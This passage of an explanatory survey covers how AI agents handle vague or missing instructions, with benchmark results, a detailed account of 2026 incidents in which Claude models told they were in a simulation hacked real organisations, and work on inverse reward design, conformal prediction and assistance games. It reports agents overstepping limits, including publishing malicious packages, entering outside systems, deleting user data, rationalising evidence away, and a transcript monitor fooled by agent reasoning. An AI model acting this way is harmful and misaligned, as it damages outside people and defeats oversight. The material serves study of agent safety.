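Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intent became vaguer. For Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target leads to an obvious question, because the agent can list the branches and ask which one the user means. A vague complaint gives the agent nothing as specific to ask about, and a warning about possible damage has no missing detail to ask for.

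The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes it easier to ask the user questions. The researchers recommend harnesses with a dedicated tool for asking. However, the extra questions did not come with fewer errors. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and in Codex it stopped with a plan less often and succeeded less often. A harness can therefore get an agent to ask more questions without getting it to ask in the runs where it would otherwise make a mistake.

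### Finishing the job and following the rules

UnderSpecBench covers single operations, most of which have one object to change. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers longer jobs, such as writing a sales report or scheduling a meeting, and scores separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it followed the rules. Each of its 48 tasks has a full instruction and six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the rules are ambiguous or missing.

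- **Goal.** The full instruction for one task asks the agent to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary", and the version with the goal missing only says where the file is.
- **Context.** The full instruction for a sales report identifies the authoritative data. The ambiguous version refers to "available task sources", and the missing version also leaves out how to submit the report.
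- **Rules.** The full instruction for scheduling a meeting forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation files. The ambiguous version forbids only material that is clearly secret, and the missing version has no such ban.

The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models were DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3.

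| Instruction | Finished the job | Followed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, most agents left the job unfinished but did nothing forbidden. Some of these runs ended with a sensible question, so the low scores overstate the failures. Unclear context was harmful and also led agents to use about 62% more text than with full instructions, probably because they searched through several possible sources.

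Unlike missing goals, missing rules did not reduce the number of jobs agents finished compared with full instructions. However, the agents broke a rule in every job they finished, and a test that checked only the finished work would have missed these violations.

The 0% is weak evidence of poor judgement, though. In the scheduling task, the instructions without the ban tell the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". The researchers also removed the warnings from the tools that open the forbidden files, so an agent that followed its instructions would break a rule it had no way of knowing. The version with ambiguous rules is a fairer test because it keeps part of the ban, and agents still broke the rules in more than half of the runs in that version.

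Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full instruction. When the instruction lacked goals, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When it lacked rules, the rate rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked what they were allowed to do. These estimates are generous, since they assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent broke no rule before asking.

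### Rankings that change with the instruction

The two GPT-5.6 models did best with full instructions and worst, on average, with incomplete ones.

| Model | Average success, incomplete instructions | Succeeded at least once in three runs | Succeeded in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 Pro | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% |
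| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% |

The models stayed in this order when the researchers added the estimated benefit of having their questions answered, so stopping to ask was not the only reason the GPT models fell behind. The five-minute limit on each run also affected the order, apart from how well each model handled gaps in the instructions. DeepSeek-v4 Flash beat the Pro version largely because it ran out of time less often.

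The choice of harness affected average success less than the choice of model did, but it had a larger effect than the model on how often agents asked questions. Average success by harness ranged from 16.2% in NanoBot to 22.2% in Codex. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Including the estimated benefit of answers moved NullClaw from 2.3 percentage points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. The best harness also varied by model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success of DeepSeek-v4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. A safety test of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

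### What an answer is worth

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask the user questions. They took tasks that agents could already do at least partly and deleted one or two details from each. Another language model, with access to the deleted details, played the user. It answered questions about those details and told the agent to use its own judgement on everything else.

The researchers tested whether each deleted detail mattered by running agents on the shortened instruction. They classed a deletion as critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the attempts ended differently, and benign if agents reliably filled the gap themselves. They discarded deletions that produced a different but valid task. For example, "find all users" is a valid instruction even if the original asked only for those aged 18 to 34.

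The clearest results come from 100 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents have to choose and use software tools. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Details deleted | Details deleted, could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
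| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The researchers selected tasks that three of these models could do, which explains the three scores of 100%. They also made half of the instructions critical, so the size of the drop partly reflects that choice. The recovery when models could ask questions is more informative. On the critical instructions, Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 76%. On the 20 benign ones, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85%, but a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

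Asking helped less on the other two benchmarks. On office tasks from TheAgentCompany, incomplete instructions cut average success from 66% to 30%, and letting agents ask questions raised it only to 37%. On software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, average success fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79% with questions allowed. Almost all of the recovery on SWE-Bench Pro came from GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of attempts and whose success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

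Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can hurt an agent's performance more than deleting it. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the tasks. When they used vague phrases instead, it passed 19.2%. One task asks for the header cells of a spreadsheet in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. If the colour is deleted, the instruction to change the background is visibly incomplete, whereas an agent told to use "a specific shade of blue" may pick one itself.

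In AM-Bench, missing goals led to less success than ambiguous ones, which seems to contradict this. But the order reversed in the estimates that included answers to the agents' questions, with success rates of 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones. For context and rules, missing information still led to less success than ambiguous information in these estimates. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a deleted detail and ask about it, but they did not test whether asking helps more after a deletion than after a vague phrase.

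### Why guessing pays

If a test gives credit only for finished jobs and nobody answers questions, an agent that stops to ask gets no credit, so even a guess with an 8.6% chance of success scores better on average. Under this scoring, DeepSeek-v4 would rank first on UnderSpecBench, with 36.8% safe successes, although it almost never asked and made the most errors.

Subtracting a point for each run with an error changes the ranking. DeepSeek-v4 drops to fourth place with 36.8 − 46.3 = −9.5, and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code moves from third to first with 21.4 − 27.0 = −5.6. All five agents score below zero, so an agent that did nothing would rank above them. Weighting errors and successes equally is arbitrary, and an error that destroys a live database does far more harm than one success could offset.

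Better tests of the finished work don't always remove the incentive to guess. *the tests passed the patch still guessed* describes a programming task in which a new shipping rule could apply to customer returns only or to the whole platform, and neither the request nor the existing code makes clear which. Changing either the returns code or the shared code could pass every available test. But changing the shared code might alter how the warehouse works, and changing only the returns code might leave the company with two conflicting rules.

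Ji and colleagues think training has the same bias as testing, since rewards for finished tasks also favour action. They recommend rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear. Telling a model to ask may not be enough. In Li, Wu and Meng's *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), models told to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore has two rewards, one for deciding correctly whether to ask and one for how much the user's reply helps the model reach the right answer.

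### The cost of too many questions

Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt the user and delay the work, and that too many erode the user's trust. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on MCP-Atlas by asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. A language model that reviewed the questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any.

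The researchers also varied how Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user, to change how burdensome asking questions seemed. For each description, they measured how much the share of intermediate goals the agent reached rose compared with when it couldn't ask.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
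| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked 142 more questions with the user who was waiting than with the busiest user, and gained 8.9 more points. On average, each extra question added about half as many points as each of the first 124, which suggests that the agent had some idea which questions mattered most.

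A fixed limit on questions can also work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limited customer-service agents built on eight language models to between one and three questions per conversation. This reduced the burden on users by 36–73%, on a measure that combines the number of questions with how hard they are to read and whether they were worth asking. The agents kept 86–94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about equally often could differ substantially in how well they recognised when a question was needed, so the number of questions is not enough to judge an agent. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents did better than a single agent on programming tasks with incomplete instructions, and it saved most of its questions for the harder tasks.

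Users could avoid being asked questions by writing fuller instructions. Naming the exact target and stating what the agent may not touch would prevent many of the errors in UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench. But Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that spelling out every requirement does not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number of them.

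Frequent questions may also make people less careful. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic treats the figure as a sign of fatigue and has built a mode that asks less often.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant that either asked clarifying questions or did not. When it asked questions, people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that violated requirements they had stated. They were more likely to accept such an error when it concerned something the assistant had just asked about.

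## Agents told they were in a simulation when they were not

Instructions can also contain false information, and in 2026 agents from several AI companies acted on it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, analyses four cases in which Claude models entered the computer systems of real outside organisations during security tests.

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses such tests to measure how well a model can hack, so it switches off the safeguards that normally block attacks.

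Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the test environments, built by the testing company Irregular, connected to the internet. The prompts also left out which systems the models were allowed to attack and where they could look for the flag.

The error became known after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a sealed test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on July 30. It found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

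| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered one company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the worst run, it also deleted user data | The company's system stopped responding |
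| Internal research model | Attacked neighbouring systems after its target shut down, and got into one | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | The model used up its text allowance |

### How the models treated the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions. Soon afterwards, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". But it decided that this internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When security scanners later installed its package, it thought they were scripted actors in the exercise.

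To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, the researchers showed other copies of the model each output from the run without context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had said this about only 1% of them, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the rest.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt. An agent that has been told it is in a simulation has good reason to doubt any single sign that it is not. Suppose the prompt makes it 99% sure, so the odds that the internet is real are 1 to 99. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, change the odds to

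(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3,

or a probability of about 91% that the internet is real. So a false premise can justify doubting each sign, but not dismissing all of them.

The signs may not be independent, though, since a sufficiently elaborate replica of the internet would produce all ten. Mythos 5 and the internal research model both settled on this explanation. It can fit almost any evidence, so an agent that relies on it needs to look for something a replica could not fake. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test. The internal model did, with mixed results. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies seemed too fast. The model concluded that it was in a replica, and when the researchers replayed this stage, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

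The researchers also used replays to test whether better evidence would have changed what Mythos 5 did. They added details that made the internet look more real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. It gave up its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

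In another replay, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%. Even a 5% chance was a good reason to stop, because attacking strangers would be much worse than failing an exercise.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part, because the company was reachable from the test network and had the right name. Evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, while evidence about permission did:

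| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

With the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

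### Who was at fault?

Anthropic initially blamed the setup. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had orders to attack, no limits on where to look and an assurance that nothing they reached was real. Security exercises often include realistic details, so such details did not prove that a target was real. On this reading, the agents followed a false specification, and the people who wrote it and failed to check it were responsible.

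Similar incidents at other companies support this reading. Gold reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that an error by Irregular had also given a Meta model internet access. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes another Irregular test, in which Google's Gemini entered three websites that it had misidentified as in scope. Because models from three companies went wrong in Irregular's tests, the test setup is an obvious possible cause.

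By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, which means pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. On this view, a well-aligned agent would have noticed that the premise was probably false, or at least stopped while it was unsure.

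The September reading is better supported, at least for Mythos 5. The false premise explains why the model first believed it was in a simulation, but not why it carried on after writing that the internet might be real. The model also misbehaved in a test that had no configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

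The setup was more to blame in the other cases. Opus 4.7 was careless about permission, but a single note would have stopped it. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but another configuration error prevented it. Anthropic accepts that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Training may have contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Many of its training tasks were simulated, which may have made it too quick to assume that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had also trained two versions of the model. One version practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded only accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable, but now considers leaving out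 those tasks a mistake. When it added more tasks of this kind to the training of a half-trained copy of Mythos 5, the copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore cannot show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because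 they notice that they are in a test.

### What the prompt would have needed to say

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to list the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

An agent that believes the second sentence can infer that whatever it reaches is not the internet. The first sentence doesn't support that inference, and it still applies if someone misconfigures the network. But the agent still has to recognise the internet, and a model convinced that it is inside a replica could go online and think it was obeying. In Anthropic's later tests, models also explained away explicit bans, for example by arguing that publishing a package to a registry isn't really "attacking" the registry.

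A list of permitted systems is more robust, because the agent can check whether a machine is on the list without deciding whether the machine is real. The researchers tested such a rule by inserting it into transcripts near Mythos 5's harmful actions. Without the rule, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the rule was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the rule, and 40% when three turns did.

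The model was already well into its plan by then, so the same rule might work better at the start of a task. But a clear list doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. The simulated tests stated a scope, and Mythos 5 still acted harmfully in 82% of runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those tests.

The list can also be wrong. If the list had identified the fictional company only by name, Opus 4.7 might still have attacked the real company with nearly the same name. Network addresses are more precise, but a cloud provider can give an address to another customer after a machine shuts down, and the internal model's target did shut down during the test. Testers can add a condition for each of these cases, but the next failure may involve a condition nobody thought to include. It is impractical to list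 every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended result, which AI researchers call the qualification problem.

A prompt can reduce the problem with a general rule that the agent should stop and report if it cannot finish the task within the permitted limits. The agent then doesn't have to work out what went wrong. Anthropic tried something similar in replays of the internal model's run, telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When the replay began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to stop therefore seems to work best before the agent has started looking for a way around the obstacle. It also has to function, unlike the one Opus 4.6 tried to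 use.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and restarted them under stricter rules. Before each test, testers now have to confirm that the environment is sealed and that the challenge has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline. They also have to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. In its own tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It has also added impossible capture-the-flag tasks to its pre-release checks. For an independent investigation, Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees.

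The AI Security Institute no longer provides internet access by default in its security tests. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account.

A monitor can also fail by treating real actions as simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

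## Treating the instruction as evidence about the goal

The people who told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access had a sealed network in mind. Their instructions were good evidence of what they wanted there but poor evidence of what they wanted on the real internet. An agent could treat every instruction as evidence of the person's goal, and interpret it in light of the situation the person had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for reward functions.

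In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that maximises the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free ground Alice was designing for. A robot that takes this into account can infer that her choice of function is not evidence about whether she wants it to avoid lava.

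### Working backwards from the stated reward

Inverse reward design assumes that people tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote down for each kind of terrain, w the weights that reflect what she really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each terrain the robot would cross in M̃ if it followed w̃. The probability that she writes down w̃ is then

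P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

The product w · φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces. The number β sets how good a designer she is: at β = 0 she picks weights at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best ones. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it receives a reward function. Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every reward the designer could have written, which stops the formula from favouring weights that rate all behaviour highly.

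In Alice's environment, the amount of lava is zero under any reward function, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every part of Z(w) and has no effect on the result. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava are independent of its beliefs about other terrain, they do not change, though it learns a good deal about dirt and grass.

### From uncertainty to caution

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a step on lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as neutral and takes any shortcut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward weights from the robot's beliefs and had it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. One step on lava then counts as −10, so the robot prefers any detour that reduces its reward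 by less than 10.

Judging a worst case also requires a reference point, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The researchers got the best results when they set the reward for the robot's average behaviour in the training environment to zero, which draws the robot towards terrain like the terrain Alice knew about.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also helped against reward hacking. In one version, two sensors agreed about all the training terrain, but lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass on the other. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the robot using the method went to a target that both sensors identified.

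In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each cell, but it still avoided lava. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same caution would make the robot avoid good things it had not seen in training, such as a pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask the designer questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) developed this into a system that proposes the new environments that should reveal most about the true reward. For example, it might show Alice a map with lava on it, and she might realise that she had forgotten about lava.

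### When a question is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to a sentence. Suppose someone tells a household robot to "clear the table", which has dishes and papers on it. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance the person means only the dishes and a 30% chance they mean everything. Doing the right thing is worth 1, clearing only the dishes when the person meant everything is worth 0, and throwing out papers the person wanted is worth -10.

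| Action | Person meant dishes only (0.7) | Person meant everything (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the dishes | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Clear everything | −10 | 1 | −6.7 |
| Ask, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The robot should ask if the question lowers the value of the outcome by less than 0.3, which is what the robot loses on average by clearing the dishes without asking. At exactly 0.3, the two options are equal. If the question lowers the value by 0.4, perhaps because the person is on the phone, asking is worth only 0.6 and clearing the dishes is worth 0.7, so the robot should clear them.

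Here the robot can simply maximise expected value, because it knows how bad each mistake would be. With lava it did not know.

The robot would need to be nearly certain to justify the risky action. If it were 90% confident that the person meant everything, clearing everything would still have an expected value of −0.1. Its confidence would have to exceed 98% for clearing everything to beat asking a question, which has a penalty of 0.2. An agent that commits to the most likely reading, as GenRL commits to a single target, would throw the papers out with only 51% confidence.

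The example assumes that the person's answer is always right. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) drops this assumption. Its simulated robot has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, who gives the right answer 80% of the time, no useful answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a correct repair and 11 for a wrong one, and asking adds 3. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because the average penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80% it should act, because the averages are 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The robot should ask when its diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. That threshold rises to 82% if asking adds 1 and falls to 24% if it adds 6.

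So the robot needs to know how often it is right. Pathak and Krishna found that six open vision-language models could not provide this figure, because their stated confidence was unrelated to whether a diagnosis was correct. Their behaviour also depended heavily on prompt layout. In half of the cases tested, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. The researchers recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

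### KnowNo and conformal prediction

One way to use a model with unreliable confidence is to check that confidence against cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called KnowNo. Suppose the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it.

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
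2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's guesses into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each. For each scenario they computed

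κ = 1 − (score of the right option),

which is high when the model gave the right option little probability. To succeed in 85% of cases, they sort these numbers and take the one in position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st smallest. If that number is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.2. A model that gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3 leaves both in the set, so the robot asks.

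This works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In practice, the researchers set the threshold slightly more strictly to be 99% confident that the guarantee held for the particular 400 examples they had collected.

The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model produces larger sets and needs help more often. In the kitchen tests, Google's PaLM 2 needed help in 67% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86%, but both met the 85% target for choosing the right plan.

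| Test on a real robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Right plan without any help | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 41% | 58% of steps |
| Tidying and using a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 62% | 67% of tasks |

In the kitchen, the robot often had the right plan but failed to carry it out, which the guarantee assumes never happens. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model lists the objects correctly, that people answer the robot's questions truthfully, and that new scenarios come from the same source as the 400 examples.

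Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers only the average success rate across instructions. If three quarters of a robot's instructions are clear and it succeeds at 95% of them, it can fail at 45% of the unclear ones and still reach 85% overall. The guarantee also treats all failures equally, so putting a metal bowl in a microwave counts the same as fetching the wrong snack. The calculation for clearing the table accounts for such differences, but it offers no guarantee if its probabilities are wrong.

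### Conformal methods in 2025 and 2026

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two related methods on their 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions and on clear versions of them. With models from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, the robot usually asked about everything or about nothing. Having the model label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain" was usually more accurate than the conformal methods. When the researchers reran KnowNo on its original, simpler tasks, it performed as Ren and colleagues had reported. The guarantee covers how often the robot succeeds, but not whether it asks about the ambiguous instructions. The models in this test are old, but this gap in the guarantee does not depend on the model.

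In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tried to reduce the number of questions a model asks. They started with a small language model that gave high confidence to wrong actions in a grid world and had to ask at every step to meet a 95% target. Ordinary training on examples reduced this to 12.7% of steps. Adding a penalty for keeping wrong options alongside the right one reduced it to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without questions from 41.2% to 49.8%.

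*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot samples several movements from its policy, predicts the result of each with a world model, and has a VLM describe the results in words. It then applies the conformal test to these descriptions and the option "none of the above". If one description survives, the robot acts. If several survive, it treats the request as unclear and asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" survives, it treats the skill as missing and asks the person to show it how to do the task.

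For long tasks, a guarantee about each step is too weak, since a robot that is right at 95% of steps may still go wrong somewhere on most long routes. KnowNo addressed this by scoring each example plan by its least certain step. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, extended the approach to robots that follow directions through buildings, on routes of any length. When the test routes were of the same kind as the calibration routes, the share of routes with the right option available at every step matched the target to within 0.2 percentage points on average. In buildings outside the calibration set, that share fell below the target. Household robots often move between familiar and unfamiliar rooms, so the assumption that new routes resemble the calibration routes is probably the hardest to satisfy.

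*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies the method outside robotics, to ensure with a chosen probability that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers.

### Assistance games

In all these systems, a person gives an instruction and the agent works out what it means. An assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), models the whole interaction. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows its parameters, θ. The assistant has to learn θ from what the human does and says. Asking a question, waiting and watching are therefore actions like any other, and the assistant chooses them when they have a higher expected reward than acting immediately.

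*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) used a small game of this kind to argue that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and stops the robot only when the action is bad, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for an action of uncertain value U,

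E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so a robot that trusts the human's judgement never loses by leaving the choice to them. If the robot is already certain of U, the two sides are equal and it has nothing to gain. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, it may even do better by ignoring them.

Early experiments with assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled them to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first learning methods for repeated games that provably work in a reasonable time. Over many rounds, the reward shared by the human and the assistant approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would earn. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game,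 assuming standard conjectures about which problems are hard to compute.

### When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

A robot that uses Bayes' rule divides its belief among only the hypotheses it starts with, so it can become almost certain of a false one if the true one is missing. For example, if it starts with only hypotheses A and B at even odds, ten observations that each fit A twice as well as B make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of A, even if both are false.

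Asking a clarifying question may not help if the robot hasn't considered the correct reading of the instruction. Suppose the person at the table wants the dishes removed and the papers stacked on a shelf. A robot that has considered only two readings asks, "Just the dishes, or everything?" The person answers "everything", and the robot, now certain of the wrong reading, throws out the papers.

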